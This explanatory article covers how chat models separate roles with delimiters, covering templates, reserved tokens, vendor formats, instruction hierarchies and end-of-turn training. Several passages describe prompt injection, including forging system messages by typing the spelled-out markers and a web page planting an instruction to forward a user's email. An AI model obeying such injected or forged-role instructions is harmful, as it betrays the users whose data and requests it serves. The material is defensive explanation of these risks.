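# Role delimiters in chat prompts and how language models tell their own turn from others'

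## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

Role delimiters are markers that separate the messages of a conversation in the input to a chat model, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. They show where each message begins and ends and which role it has, meaning whether it comes from the company that runs the model, the developer of an application, the user, the model itself or a program the model has called. A chat app displays these messages as separate bubbles, but the model receives them as one long sequence with delimiters in it. The model has to tell its own words from everyone else's using that sequence and what it learned in training about such sequences.

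### Tokens, base models and chat models

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these pieces and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A code sample in OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, contains the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." as eight numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The figure 2 is number 17 both times, and 220 is a space. The model uses the numbers so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, and this loop produces every reply from a chat model.

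Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue documents. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also produce another question, since many web pages are lists of questions. To get a model that answers reliably, developers train the base model further on example conversations. The result is called an instruction-tuned model (also an "instruct" or "chat" model). Hugging Face's course page *Messages and Special Tokens* gives SmolLM2-135M as an example of a base model and SmolLM2-135M-Instruct as its instruction-tuned version.

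The tuned model still predicts the next token. According to *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the Transformers software library, all models of this type continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained for chat. Tuning changes which continuation is likely, so an answer is now likely to follow text laid out as a conversation that ends in a question. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, similarly says that a language model can continue any input, but that OpenAI has tuned its models on conversations and designed them to play only the assistant.

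### From a list of messages to one sequence

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The Model Spec defines five roles:

- system, for messages that OpenAI adds
- developer, for messages from whoever built the application
- user, for input from end users, and also a catch-all for other data that a developer wants to hand to the model
- assistant, for what the model generates
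- tool, for the output of a program such as a code interpreter

Many other formats have no developer role and put the developer's instructions in the system message.

The application, not the model, sets each message's role. This role indicates where the text came from, but it can be wrong. For example, OpenAI allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated.

The chat template, usually a small program distributed with the model, turns the list of messages into one sequence. Hugging Face prints a simplified version of the template for SmolLM2-Instruct. It loops through the messages and, for each one, writes an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the content and a closing marker. If the list does not start with a system message, the template inserts one telling the model that it is a helpful assistant named SmolLM, so the model can receive a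 system message that no participant in the conversation wrote. Formats differ between vendors, and even between two models tuned from the same base. Hugging Face warns that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

In this example, before the model answers, the application holds a list of two entries. The first has the role "system" and the content "Answer concisely." The second has the role "user" and the content "What is 2 + 2?" A template like SmolLM2's turns this list into pieces 1 to 7 of the sequence below, and the model adds pieces 8 and 9 when it answers.

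| Order | Piece of the sequence | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opening marker, the word "system", line break | role header: a system message begins | template |
| 2 | Answer concisely. | content | developer |
| 3 | closing marker, line break | the system message ends | template |
| 4 | opening marker, the word "user", line break | role header: a user message begins | template |
| 5 | What is 2 + 2? | content | user |
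| 6 | closing marker, line break | the user message ends | template |
| 7 | opening marker, the word "assistant", line break | generation prompt: **the model starts to write after this piece** | template |
| 8 | 2 + 2 = 4. | content | model |
| 9 | closing marker | end-of-turn token: the answer ends | model |

Piece 7 is the generation prompt, an assistant role header with no message after it yet. It makes the model more likely to produce an answer. Without it, according to Hugging Face, the model may behave strangely, for example by continuing the user's message instead of replying to it. Some formats need no generation prompt. Piece 9 is the end-of-turn token, which the model learned in training to produce when its answer is complete. When the software detects this token, it stops the loop and stores "2 + 2 = 4." as the third entry in the list, with the role "assistant".

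Suppose the user now asks, "What about 9 / 2?" The model has no memory of the first exchange, so the template renders the whole list again, now with four messages. The model processes it all from the start, as it does for every reply. This input includes the model's earlier answer, between two markers that the software wrote. If a developer had typed a sentence under the assistant label, it would appear in exactly the same form.

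The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka distinguishes the system prompt from the template, though people often call both the "prompt". The system prompt is content, so changing it changes one instruction, while the template is an encoding, so changing it can alter the boundaries around every message. A model given a different template from the one used in training can often still answer, especially if the request is simple, but it becomes less reliable. Typical symptoms, according to Raschka, include echoing the user, writing both sides of the conversation, ignoring the system message and stopping in the wrong place. The cause can be hard to see. For example, if a programmer renders the conversation to text and tokenizes it in a separate step, the tokenizer may add another copy of the token that opens the whole sequence, and the decoded prompt will look almost the same as before.

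### Prefill

Prefill is text that someone other than the model places in the assistant turn, most often the start of an answer. For example, a developer who wants a reply in JSON, a structured data format, can add a final assistant message that contains only the first few characters of a JSON record. The template then leaves off the closing marker, and the model continues the unfinished message. In the example above, a prefill of "The sum is" would go between pieces 7 and 8. Starting a new assistant turn and continuing an open one are different operations, and the Transformers library returns an error if a programmer asks for both at once. Prefill can also be a complete assistant message, closed and followed by a new question, which the model then answers as though the earlier message were part of the conversation record. For reasoning models that write out working before an answer, Hugging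 Face documents a way to prefill the working as well. Researchers often use prefill to put words in the assistant turn and see how the model responds.

### One reserved token or several ordinary ones

The opening and closing markers in the table are reserved tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as vocabulary entries that carry structural rather than linguistic meaning. Ordinary text should never produce them. Like any other entry, a reserved token has a number (200006 for the marker that opens a message in harmony) and a learned vector, the list of values the model uses in its computations. When developers tune the model for conversation after its first training, that vector appears at every genuine message boundary.

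Each marker also has a spelling in keyboard characters, because people need to write it in places such as template files. Anyone can type the same characters into a message, which causes trouble. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the opening marker is spelled with twelve characters. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that these characters can reach the model either as the single reserved token or as six ordinary tokens of the sort that any other text produces. Both versions decode to the same string, which is what appears in the request, the text on the server and the audit log. A person reading the log therefore cannot tell which version the model received.

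The tokenizer's settings determine whether text that spells out a reserved token becomes that token. The tokenizer runs on the server, so whoever operates the model chooses the settings. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes a switch for this. By default, the library keeps the spelling of a reserved token whole. With the switch on, it splits `<s>`, which marks the start of a text in some models, into three tokens, one for each character. Zhan and colleagues note that vLLM, a common serving program, passes the Qwen3 marker to the model as the reserved token even when it occurs inside a tool's output. Some tokenizers have a stricter option. The one documented on pub.dev's *encode method* page raises an error when it meets such text, unless the programmer has specified how to handle it.

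The user in the worked example could have ended the question by typing the closing marker, the opening marker, the word "system" and an instruction. Under the default setting, the sequence would then contain a system message that didn't come from the template, and its markers would have the same token numbers as the genuine ones. If the server split the typed markers, the sequence would instead contain a user message with some odd punctuation. The server has to split markers only in message contents, since splitting the whole rendered string would break up the genuine markers too. The model can behave differently under the two encodings, in some cases very differently.

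### Roles as ranks

An attacker can gain from forging a system message because a message's role determines its authority as well as identifying its source. In the Model Spec, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages, but no message can override certain rules in the Spec itself. Tool messages and quoted text in user messages have no authority. Neither do assistant messages, so the model should not treat its own earlier words as instructions. OpenAI's harmony guide gives a slightly different order, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool, but both documents rank system above user and user above tool output.

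Researchers call such an order an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a policy, ordered by trust, for resolving conflicts between instructions. In OpenAI's example, a developer sets the model up as a math tutor that must not give away answers, and a user asks for only the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should start factoring the equation with the user without giving the solution.

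OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it updates the rules on conflicting instructions and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Every version of the Spec is a statement of intent, and OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

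Prompt injection is an attack on this ranking. The attacker puts an instruction into text from an untrusted source, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys it as though it came from a trusted one. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. The page arrives in a tool message, so the instruction has no authority, and the model should treat it as material to summarise rather than as a command. The attacker may write the instruction in plain words, or surround it with forged delimiters so that it appears to come from the user or the system.

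The template writes each marker in a fixed place, so as long as no message contains a stray reserved token, a few lines of code can recover from the token numbers where every message begins and whose it is. The model does not run such code. It receives the markers as a few vectors among what may be many thousands, along with other clues about who is speaking, such as a passage's style, subject and position in the sequence. It could rely on the markers or on those other clues to tell whose turn it is.

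## What the main delimiter formats specify

The markers vary by developer. Older chat formats label each speaker with ordinary words, while later ones use reserved tokens for more of the structure. The developers' documentation describes how each format opens and closes a turn and where it places the model's reasoning and tool results.

### Plain-text labels

Anthropic's older interface for its Claude models, the Text Completions API, takes a conversation as one string. According to Anthropic's *Legacy API*, each user turn starts with two line breaks and `Human:`, and each model turn starts with two line breaks and `Assistant:`. The string must begin with a user turn and end with a model turn, which the model then completes. The API rejects a string with only one line break before `Assistant:`, but silently corrects smaller errors, such as a space after the last colon.

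In this format, only the start of the next turn marks the end of the previous one. According to a comment in Anthropic's programming library, the company's models stop on the Human label, so an answer ends when the model begins to write the user's next turn. The system prompt has no label, and Anthropic told developers to put it before the first Human turn. Anthropic's 2026 documentation still covers this interface and uses Claude Haiku 5.5 in its example. These rules concern what developers send, and the token sequence that reaches Claude may differ.

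*Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) compares five models' templates and reports that DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an open-weight model, uses similar labels, "User" and "Assistant". Such labels are ordinary text, so a user who pastes in a transcript with the same labels adds turns to the conversation. No tokenizer setting can separate the pasted labels from the genuine ones, because both consist of the same tokens.

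### ChatML

OpenAI published Chat Markup Language (ChatML) in 2023 as the format underlying its ChatGPT models. Users in the forum thread *What are the plans with ChatML in the future?* noticed that the document describing it had later disappeared from OpenAI's Python repository, but *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) includes a copy. ChatML puts one reserved token before the role name and another after the content, as SmolLM2's template does.

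The role name is an ordinary word. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* includes a short conversation as seven token numbers, in which the opening marker is 100264 and the closing marker is 100265. The word "user" is 882 and "assistant" is 78191, and neither is on the list of special tokens in Microsoft's code. The reserved token therefore marks the start of a header, and a common English word identifies whose message follows.

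OpenAI's document showed two ways to write such a conversation. One is a list that keeps the reserved tokens separate from the message text. The other is a single string, which OpenAI called the "unsafe raw string" format because a user can type the markers into a message. OpenAI compared this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. It also wrote that ChatML makes the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, especially the boundary between human and AI text. OpenAI saw this as an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since the model could distinguish instructions from the developer, the user and its own input.

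That argument assumes that a model will use the information the markers carry, which the same document gives reason to doubt. OpenAI had so far trained its models on only a few system messages, so examples in user messages influenced them much more. The system label didn't yet have the effect OpenAI wanted, even though it was in the sequence.

Developers were also responsible for protecting their applications against typed markers. Microsoft advised them to keep the markers out of user input, but its own sample code inserts each message into a raw string without checking it. The guide also recommended setting the closing marker as a stop sequence so that generation would end there.

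OpenAI recommended showing a model examples of good answers in system messages, with a name field identifying the speaker as an example user or example assistant. Microsoft put the examples in ordinary user and assistant messages, where no marker distinguishes them from the model's own earlier answers.

Other developers adopted ChatML's layout, including Alibaba for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and Liquid AI for its current LFM3 family, which adds a tool role for the results of function calls. OpenAI itself moved to a different format. In an example from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) uses separate reserved tokens for the recipient of a message, the start of its content and the end of the turn. The application always sets the role, and the model generates the content and the end-of-turn token.

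### Llama and the earlier Gemma models

The chat format of Llama 2, a 2023 open-weight model from Meta, has no role names. `[INST]` opens a user message and `[/INST]` closes it. The model's answer follows directly, without a header, and finishes with the end-of-sequence token. The system prompt sits inside the first user message, between another pair of markers.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama 2's bracket markers, such as `[INST]`, under "Special Tokens", but the tokenizer treats them as ordinary text, so any user could produce the identical tokens by typing them. *Tokenization Gotchas* shows `[INST]` as three tokens (518, 25580 and 29962) and `<<SYS>>`, which opens the system prompt, as four. It also reports that Hugging Face's library and Axolotl, a program for training models, render the same Llama 2 conversation differently, by a space after the start token.

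Meta switched to role headers with Llama 3. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1*, one reserved token opens the header, the role name follows as a word, and another reserved token closes it. The roles are system, user, assistant and "ipython", which marks tool results and is named after a program for running Python code interactively.

Llama 3.1 has two closing tokens for the model's messages. The end-of-turn token means the model has finished responding to the user, and the end-of-message token means it has called a tool and needs the result to continue. The model produces the end-of-message token only when it calls a built-in tool or when the system prompt contains a particular line about the ipython environment. Without that line, a call to a developer's own tool ends with the end-of-turn token, so this token doesn't always mean the user should speak next.

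For Llama 4, Meta shortened the spellings of the header and end-of-turn tokens. The Llama 4 edition of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* no longer lists an end-of-message token, and its examples close tool calls with the end-of-turn token. It lists the fourth role as "tool", although the token sequence still uses "ipython".

Google's Gemma models, up to and including Gemma 3, have one reserved token to open a turn and one to close it. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* allows only two roles, "user" and "model" (rather than "assistant"), and tells developers to put system-level instructions at the start of the first user message. As in Llama 2, the developer's words and the user's words share a turn, and no delimiter separates them. Google's list of control tokens includes "user" and "model", although both are written as ordinary words. The formatting page says that developers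 who tune a Gemma base model themselves can choose any markers, as long as they use the same ones when training and running the model.

### Harmony

OpenAI published the harmony format with its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a start token, followed by a header that can include a channel and a recipient as well as a role. A separate token marks the end of the header and the beginning of the content.

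Channels divide the assistant's messages by purpose. The final channel holds what the user should see. The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI didn't train this reasoning to the same safety standards as final answers and tells developers not to show it to users. Most tool calls go to the commentary channel. The names of roles and channels are again ordinary vocabulary entries. In OpenAI's code sample, "assistant" is number 173781 and "final" is 17196, while the markers around them are numbered from 200002 upwards.

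Harmony has three ways to close a message:

- the end token (200007) closes a complete message, and the model may follow it with another message of its own
- the return token (200002) shows that the model has finished its whole response
- the call token (200012) shows that the model wants a tool to run

Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The application supplies the start token and the word "assistant". In an analysis message, the model writes that it needs the weather function, then closes the message with the end token. Next it writes a new header that includes the word "assistant", the commentary channel and the function's name as recipient. It then writes the function's arguments and the call token, and the software stops the model and runs the function. The result returns in a message addressed to the assistant, with the function's name as its role, and the model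 resumes.

In this process, the application sets the role of the first message in a response, but the model predicts the role in each later message's header as it does any other token. In OpenAI's 2024 design, the application always set the role.

The stored conversation also differs slightly from what the model produced. OpenAI tells developers to replace the return token with the end token when they add an answer to the history. The model therefore learns to finish its answers with the return token, even though its earlier answers in the history have the end token instead.

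### Gemma 4

Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, has new turn tokens and a proper system role, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. The model's role name is still "model". A reserved token in the system message turns on reasoning, and the model then writes its reasoning between a pair of channel tokens at the start of its turn. Tool definitions, tool calls and tool responses each have their own pair of tokens around them.

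Llama 3.1 and harmony put a tool's result in a separate message, but Gemma 4 keeps it inside the model's turn. In Google's example, the model writes its tool call and the marker that opens the tool's response, then stops. The application runs the tool, inserts the result and adds the closing marker, and the model continues with its answer. Google tells developers to store both the call and the response under the assistant role. A Gemma 4 model turn can therefore contain text from a web page or a database, and only the markers around the tool's response show that the model didn't write it.

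The formats compare as follows. "None given" means that the developer's description sets no place for that kind of text.

| Format | What opens a turn | What closes a turn | Is the role name reserved? | Reasoning | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and Assistant labels | two line breaks, a word and a colon | the next label | no | none given | none given |
| ChatML (2023) | reserved token, role name, line break | reserved token | no | none given; Qwen3 and LFM3 put it at the start of the assistant turn | none given; LFM3 has a tool role |
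| Llama 2 | bracket marker for the user, nothing for the model | bracket marker for the user, end-of-text token for the model | no role names | none given | none given |
| Llama 3.1 | role name between two reserved tokens | end-of-turn token, or end-of-message token after some tool calls | no | none given | message with the role "ipython" |
| Gemma, up to 3 | reserved token, role name | reserved token | on the list of control tokens, but spelled as an ordinary word | none given | none given |
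| Harmony | start token, role name and other header fields | end, return or call token | no | analysis channel | message with the tool's name as its role |
| Gemma 4 | reserved token, role name | reserved token | as in earlier Gemma models | thought channel inside the model's turn | inside the model's turn, between reserved tokens |

### The template as a program

Besides putting markers around messages, a chat template can add text that nobody in the conversation wrote and leave out text that the model wrote.

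Some chat templates, such as SmolLM2's, add a default system prompt. Qwen2.5's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that such prompts help models answer questions like "Who are you?" Qwen3 has no default prompt but can still name its creator, so it must have learned this in training.

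Templates can also control whether a model reasons before it answers. If a developer turns reasoning off in Qwen3, the template adds an empty reasoning block after the assistant header. The software prefills this block, already opened and closed, in the model's own turn, and the model continues with the answer. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen model, always opened the block and left it open, so the model had to reason every time. LFM3 opens the block by default, but a developer can switch this off.

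Google does the same for some sizes of Gemma 4. A table in Google's *Gemma の思考モード*, a Japanese guide to the models' thinking mode, shows that with reasoning off, the template for the two larger models adds an empty thought channel, but the template for the two smaller ones does not. The larger models sometimes write a thought channel even when reasoning is off, and Google suggests adding the empty channel to steady them. According to a user's report on Hugging Face, *Fix chat_template*, the template for these models adds the empty channel to the new turn but not to earlier model turns. If the report is right, a model's past answers are formatted slightly differently from the one it is about to write.

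Many templates also remove old reasoning. Before each reply, Qwen3's template finds the latest user message, not counting tool results, and deletes the reasoning from all assistant messages before it. Reasoning after that message stays, so a model in the middle of several tool calls can still use its current plan. Deleting the older reasoning saves tokens and keeps old plans out of new tasks.

Other developers currently specify much the same behaviour:

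- Liquid AI's template for LFM3 removes reasoning from before the latest user message, unless the developer sets an option to preserve it.
- Google tells developers that they must strip Gemma 4's thoughts from the previous turn before sending the conversation back. They must not remove thoughts between the tool calls of a single turn.
- OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop all analysis messages once the model has given a final answer. If the last assistant message was a tool call, they should keep the analysis messages written since the previous final answer.

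In long-running tasks, a model without its earlier reasoning may repeat the same reasoning, so Google recommends summarising the thoughts and returning the summary as normal text. Developers can format the summary as they like because Google didn't explicitly train Gemma 4 on prompts containing raw thoughts, apart from the tool-call case.

OpenAI's harmony guide illustrates this with a short conversation. When the user asks what 2 + 2 is, gpt-oss first writes an analysis message describing the question as simple arithmetic, then gives the answer. When the user next asks about 9 / 2, the prompt includes the earlier answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", but not the analysis message. The model therefore reads an edited record of what it wrote. If the user asks why it gave an earlier answer, it may not have access to the reasoning that led to it.

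### Running a model with the wrong template

Developers warn strongly against departing from a model's format but usually give no figures. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a badly formatted prompt can cause cascading problems in gpt-oss's output and will at least make its function calls worse. Even official files may depart from the published format. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user compared the template distributed with gpt-oss-120b against OpenAI's published format and described several differences, mostly in how the template handles tool calls.

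Recent results are more mixed than the warnings suggest. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports how six models did on 200 mathematics questions with and without their own templates, with the same prompt wording and one worked example in both cases. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually substantially. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model family, reports a similar but more limited effect. Some instruction-tuned models did better on certain tasks without their templates, so the paper gives the higher of the two scores for each model and task.

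*CaLLM* (2026) compares Gemma 3's performance with its native format and with the Alpaca template, a plain-text layout from a different model. On the TRACE-8 benchmark, the mean score was 0.31 with the Alpaca template and 0.21 with the native format, which didn't score higher on any task. The gap was largest on tasks that require structured output, such as code. On a second benchmark, CITB-19, the two templates were nearly level, at 0.34 and 0.35. This result is evidence about mismatched templates only if the researchers ran the tuned version of Gemma 3, because the base model has had no chat training in the native format.

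These findings show that a model doesn't always perform best with its own template. They don't contradict the developers' warnings about turns and tools, because the benchmarks score answers to single questions. Even a base model can continue the pattern of a mathematics question with a worked example, and the score doesn't measure whether the model stopped in the right place, followed a system message or treated a tool's output as a request. Testing those behaviours with the wrong template would reveal more about role delimiters.

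Other effects of a missing template don't appear in accuracy scores. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that switching the template on and off, without changing the model's weights, changed the voice in which the model referred to itself. The template also matters during further training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models became much worse at following instructions when they were first taught new facts using plain sentences without a template. The next attempt wrapped every sentence as a user message and left the assistant turn unused.

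Rendering and tokenizing a conversation in separate steps can cause a smaller mismatch, a doubled start token. llama.cpp, a program that runs models on personal computers, prints a warning when it detects this. A puzzled user copied that warning into the thread *about bos token*. Hugging Face's documentation says that duplicated tokens hurt performance but doesn't specify by how much. The extra token shifts every later token by one position, which can change the output even if the software always picks the most probable next token.

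Developers' documentation specifies which tokens should surround a message, and the token IDs can show whether a particular program inserted them. Neither shows how much those tokens influence a model. For example, OpenAI's ChatML models gave more weight to user messages than to system messages, even though the system messages were labeled, and Gemma 4's larger models sometimes reason when the template is meant to prevent it.

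## How training teaches a model to end its turn

A chat format can reserve a token to mark the end of a message, but the model has to produce it at the right moment. At every step, the model gives the end-of-turn token some probability of coming next, and it learns this prediction from examples. A training mistake can impair the prediction without affecting the model's other abilities.

### Which tokens count in training

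The training that turns a base model into a chat model usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on complete example conversations, laid out by the chat template. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It adds the results into a single number, the loss, and adjusts the model to make that number smaller:

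L = −Σₜ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. The loss mask, mₜ, is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. A masked token adds nothing, although the model still reads it as context for later tokens.

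The usual mask for the arithmetic conversation from earlier, with a second exchange added, looks like this:

| Part of the conversation | Who writes it when the model is in use | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|
| system message and its markers | developer and template | 0 |
| "What is 2 + 2?" and its markers | user and template | 0 |
| assistant role header | template | 0 |
| "2 + 2 = 4." | model | **1** |
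| end-of-turn token | model | **1** |
| "What about 9 / 2?" and its markers | user and template | 0 |
| assistant role header | template | 0 |
| "9 / 2 = 4.5." | model | **1** |
| end-of-turn token | model | **1** |

The mask follows from the middle column. The software supplies the assistant role header as the generation prompt, so the model never needs to predict it, but the model must learn to produce the end-of-turn token itself and stop there. Hugging Face gives this reason in the documentation for TRL, its library for training language models. TRL's version of the template for LFM2, a Liquid AI model family, excludes the header from the loss and includes the end-of-turn token.

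Harmony needs a different mask, because the model writes the headers of its later messages itself and those headers have to count.

Some text inside a model's turn should not count toward the training loss. In a task with several steps, the sequence mixes the model's reasoning and tool calls with inserted tool results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, advises developers to mask all inserted text, since otherwise they train the model to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice. This matters for a format like Gemma 4's, which puts tool results inside the model's turn. The guide suggests building the mask piece by piece along with the sequence, then checking automatically that the mask is as long as the sequence, that it contains only zeros and ones, and that at least one token counts. These checks would not catch a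 mask whose only error was leaving out the end-of-turn token.

It is easy to leave the end-of-turn token out of the text the model is trained to produce. Most templates don't record which parts of their output the model should learn, so TRL replaces them with its own versions during training. In the original template for Cohere2 models, one instruction writes the end-of-turn token after every message, whatever its role, so marking only the assistant's part would leave the token out. TRL's version puts the instruction in each role's part, so the marked text includes the assistant's end-of-turn token.

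Every token that counts towards the loss, apart from the end token, also teaches the model not to stop. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so when training raises the probability of the next token in the answer, it lowers the probability of the end token. Training on a 200-token answer slightly lowers the end token's probability at 200 positions and raises it at one, after the answer. If the developers mask the end token, training on the answer only teaches the model not to stop.

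### How the probability of stopping determines length

The length of a model's answers depends heavily on this probability. Suppose a model can stop only at the end of a sentence, and each time it gives the end-of-turn token the same probability, h. The chance that it runs past n sentence endings is (1 − h)ⁿ, and its answers average 1/h sentences.

If h, the probability of the end-of-turn token at each sentence ending, is 0.2, the average answer has 5 sentences, and about 11% of answers run past ten. Lowering h by 18 percentage points, to 0.02, makes the average answer ten times as long, at 50 sentences. About 82% of answers then run past ten sentences, and 36% run past fifty.

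Neither value of h would work well. Suppose a question needs a ten-sentence answer. With h at 0.2, only 13% of answers reach the tenth sentence. With h at 0.02, 83% do, but those run 49 sentences too long on average. A useful model needs a very low probability of stopping until the answer is complete and a very high one after that, so it has to learn what a finished answer looks like.

### When the end token drops out of the loss

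In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) of Baidu describe how a mask caused a model to lose the ability to stop. They continued pretraining an existing model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning questions.

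To check whether the drop reflected a loss of reasoning ability, the researchers examined the answers to 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers. After the extra training, the text that reached the scoring program began with the correct answer 69% of the time, up from 50%. But 63% of these correct answers had more text after them, and the program rejected them because BBH mostly requires an exact match. In one reply, "So the answer is Yes." was followed directly by the address and title of a page from a finance forum. About 60% of the extra passages began with the token that opens a new web document in Baidu's training data.

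The training data contained end tokens correctly placed between documents, but the training program had excluded them from the loss. Li and colleagues repeated the continued pretraining with the same data and settings, but included the end token in the loss. The BBH score rose to 66.44, well above where the model had started. The share of answers that began correctly hardly changed, at 69.3%, but the scoring program accepted 99.7% of them, up from 37.3%, because the model now stopped after answering.

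The two runs differed only in the mask, so this is strong evidence that the mask caused the difference, although it comes from one model and one run of each kind. The end token in these runs closes a document rather than a message, but a model learns to produce an end-of-turn token in the same way. The original model could already stop, and added extra text after only 0.18% of its correct answers. Training without the end token undid that ability, which is to be expected if training on every other token makes stopping slightly less likely.

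Padding can introduce the same fault into chat training. Training programs process several conversations at once and add filler tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) explains that programs for ordinary left-to-right models leave this padding out of the loss. This is harmless in itself, but if a developer uses the end token as padding and the program identifies padding only by its token number, it will leave the genuine end tokens out of the loss too.

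### When two models use different end tokens

Base models usually have a token that closes a document, and their chat versions also use one that closes a message. Each model comes with a configuration file that lists the tokens at which the software should stop generating. The list for the Qwen3 base models contains only the end-of-text token, and the tuned versions add the closing marker from ChatML. For Llama 3.2, the base list has one token and the tuned list has three: end of text, end of message and end of turn.

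Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, show how this difference can destroy a model's ability to stop. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model scores each token the student wrote. The score for a token y is:

A = ln p_teacher(y) − ln p_student(y)

If the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does, the score is negative and training makes the student less likely to write it.

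The main experiment used mathematics problems to train the student, the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the tuned Qwen3-4B as its teacher. Early in training, the student gave the end-of-text token a probability of about 0.8 at the end of an answer. The teacher was also likely to stop there, but with the ChatML marker. If the teacher gave the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001, the score would be ln(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7, which would strongly push the student away from stopping at a point where both models were likely to stop.

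The student couldn't switch to the teacher's end token either, because the teacher scores only tokens that the student writes, and the student gave that token a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, the student would have to finish about 100 billion answers to produce the token once, but it wrote only 12,800 in all of training. The probability of its own end token fell almost to zero, and its answers grew until they reached the length limit. In one test, the student reached the correct answer to a competition problem after 1,094 tokens and then wrote another 7,098, repeating a "Final Answer" block 704 times.

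Yang and colleagues first tried to fix this by having the software stop at either token while the student wrote its practice answers. This made almost no difference, since the student practically never wrote the second token and training still penalised the first. Three changes to the training signal did work, about equally well. One adds up the probabilities of all the end tokens and compares the teacher's total with the student's. If the teacher's total were 0.9 and the student's 0.8, the score would be slightly positive (0.12), so training would encourage the student to stop.

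The researchers found the same problem with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Adding up the probabilities shortened both models' answers, though Llama's were still much longer than the teacher's. The Gemma base model and its tuned version list the same end tokens, so a developer comparing their configuration files would find nothing wrong. But the base model favours the end-of-text token, while the tuned version favours the end-of-turn token.

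Mismatched tokens don't explain every failure to stop. Yang and colleagues also used K2-Horizon-7B, a model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. A student that started from the pretrained copy already gave the teacher's end token a usable probability and learned to stop with it. Later in the same run, it lost that ability, with or without the correction, and the researchers did not identify the cause. Across the released copies, most of the shift from the end-of-text token to the turn-ending one took place in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

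All these experiments used single questions, where every end token has the same effect. In a conversation with tools, the tokens can have different effects, as Llama 3.1's end-of-message and end-of-turn tokens do. Yang and colleagues warn that treating such tokens as interchangeable could disrupt such a conversation.

### Running on into the user's turn

When a model fails to stop, its next words depend on what usually follows text like its own output. Baidu's model often started another web page. In a conversation, the user's message usually follows the assistant's, so a chat model that doesn't stop may write a user role header and then a message in the user's name.

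A model may write a user message even after it ends its own turn correctly. Suppose a developer runs the tuned version of Llama 3.2 with the base model's list of end tokens. The model finishes its answer and produces the end-of-turn token, but that token isn't on the list, so the software keeps generating text. The most likely continuation is the header of a new message. Users of several products have reported invented user messages, but these don't prove that training failed, because the software can also be at fault. Researchers also sometimes make a model write user turns on purpose.

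A model can still write the user's messages even if they were masked in fine-tuning. Masking gives the model no practice in writing them at that stage, but it already learned to continue all kinds of transcripts in pretraining.

Most serving software lets developers add a stop sequence, a string of text that makes the software halt even if the model has not produced an end token. The Human label in Anthropic's older text format and ChatML's closing marker can both be used this way. If neither an end token nor a stop sequence appears, a length limit ends the answer.

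Stop sequences have several weaknesses:

- They work only if the model writes the string. A stop sequence for the web-document token would have caught about 60% of the extra passages from Baidu's model and missed the rest. It would do nothing about a model that repeats its final answer hundreds of times.
- They can cut off a good answer. If a user asks for a sample dialogue with the same labels as the chat format, the software will stop at the first matching label.
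- They can hide a fault. If the software halts just as the model starts a user message, the reader sees a normal answer. Someone who wants to know whether the model ended its own turn has to look at the tokens it produced or at the reason the software recorded for stopping.

### Stopping too early

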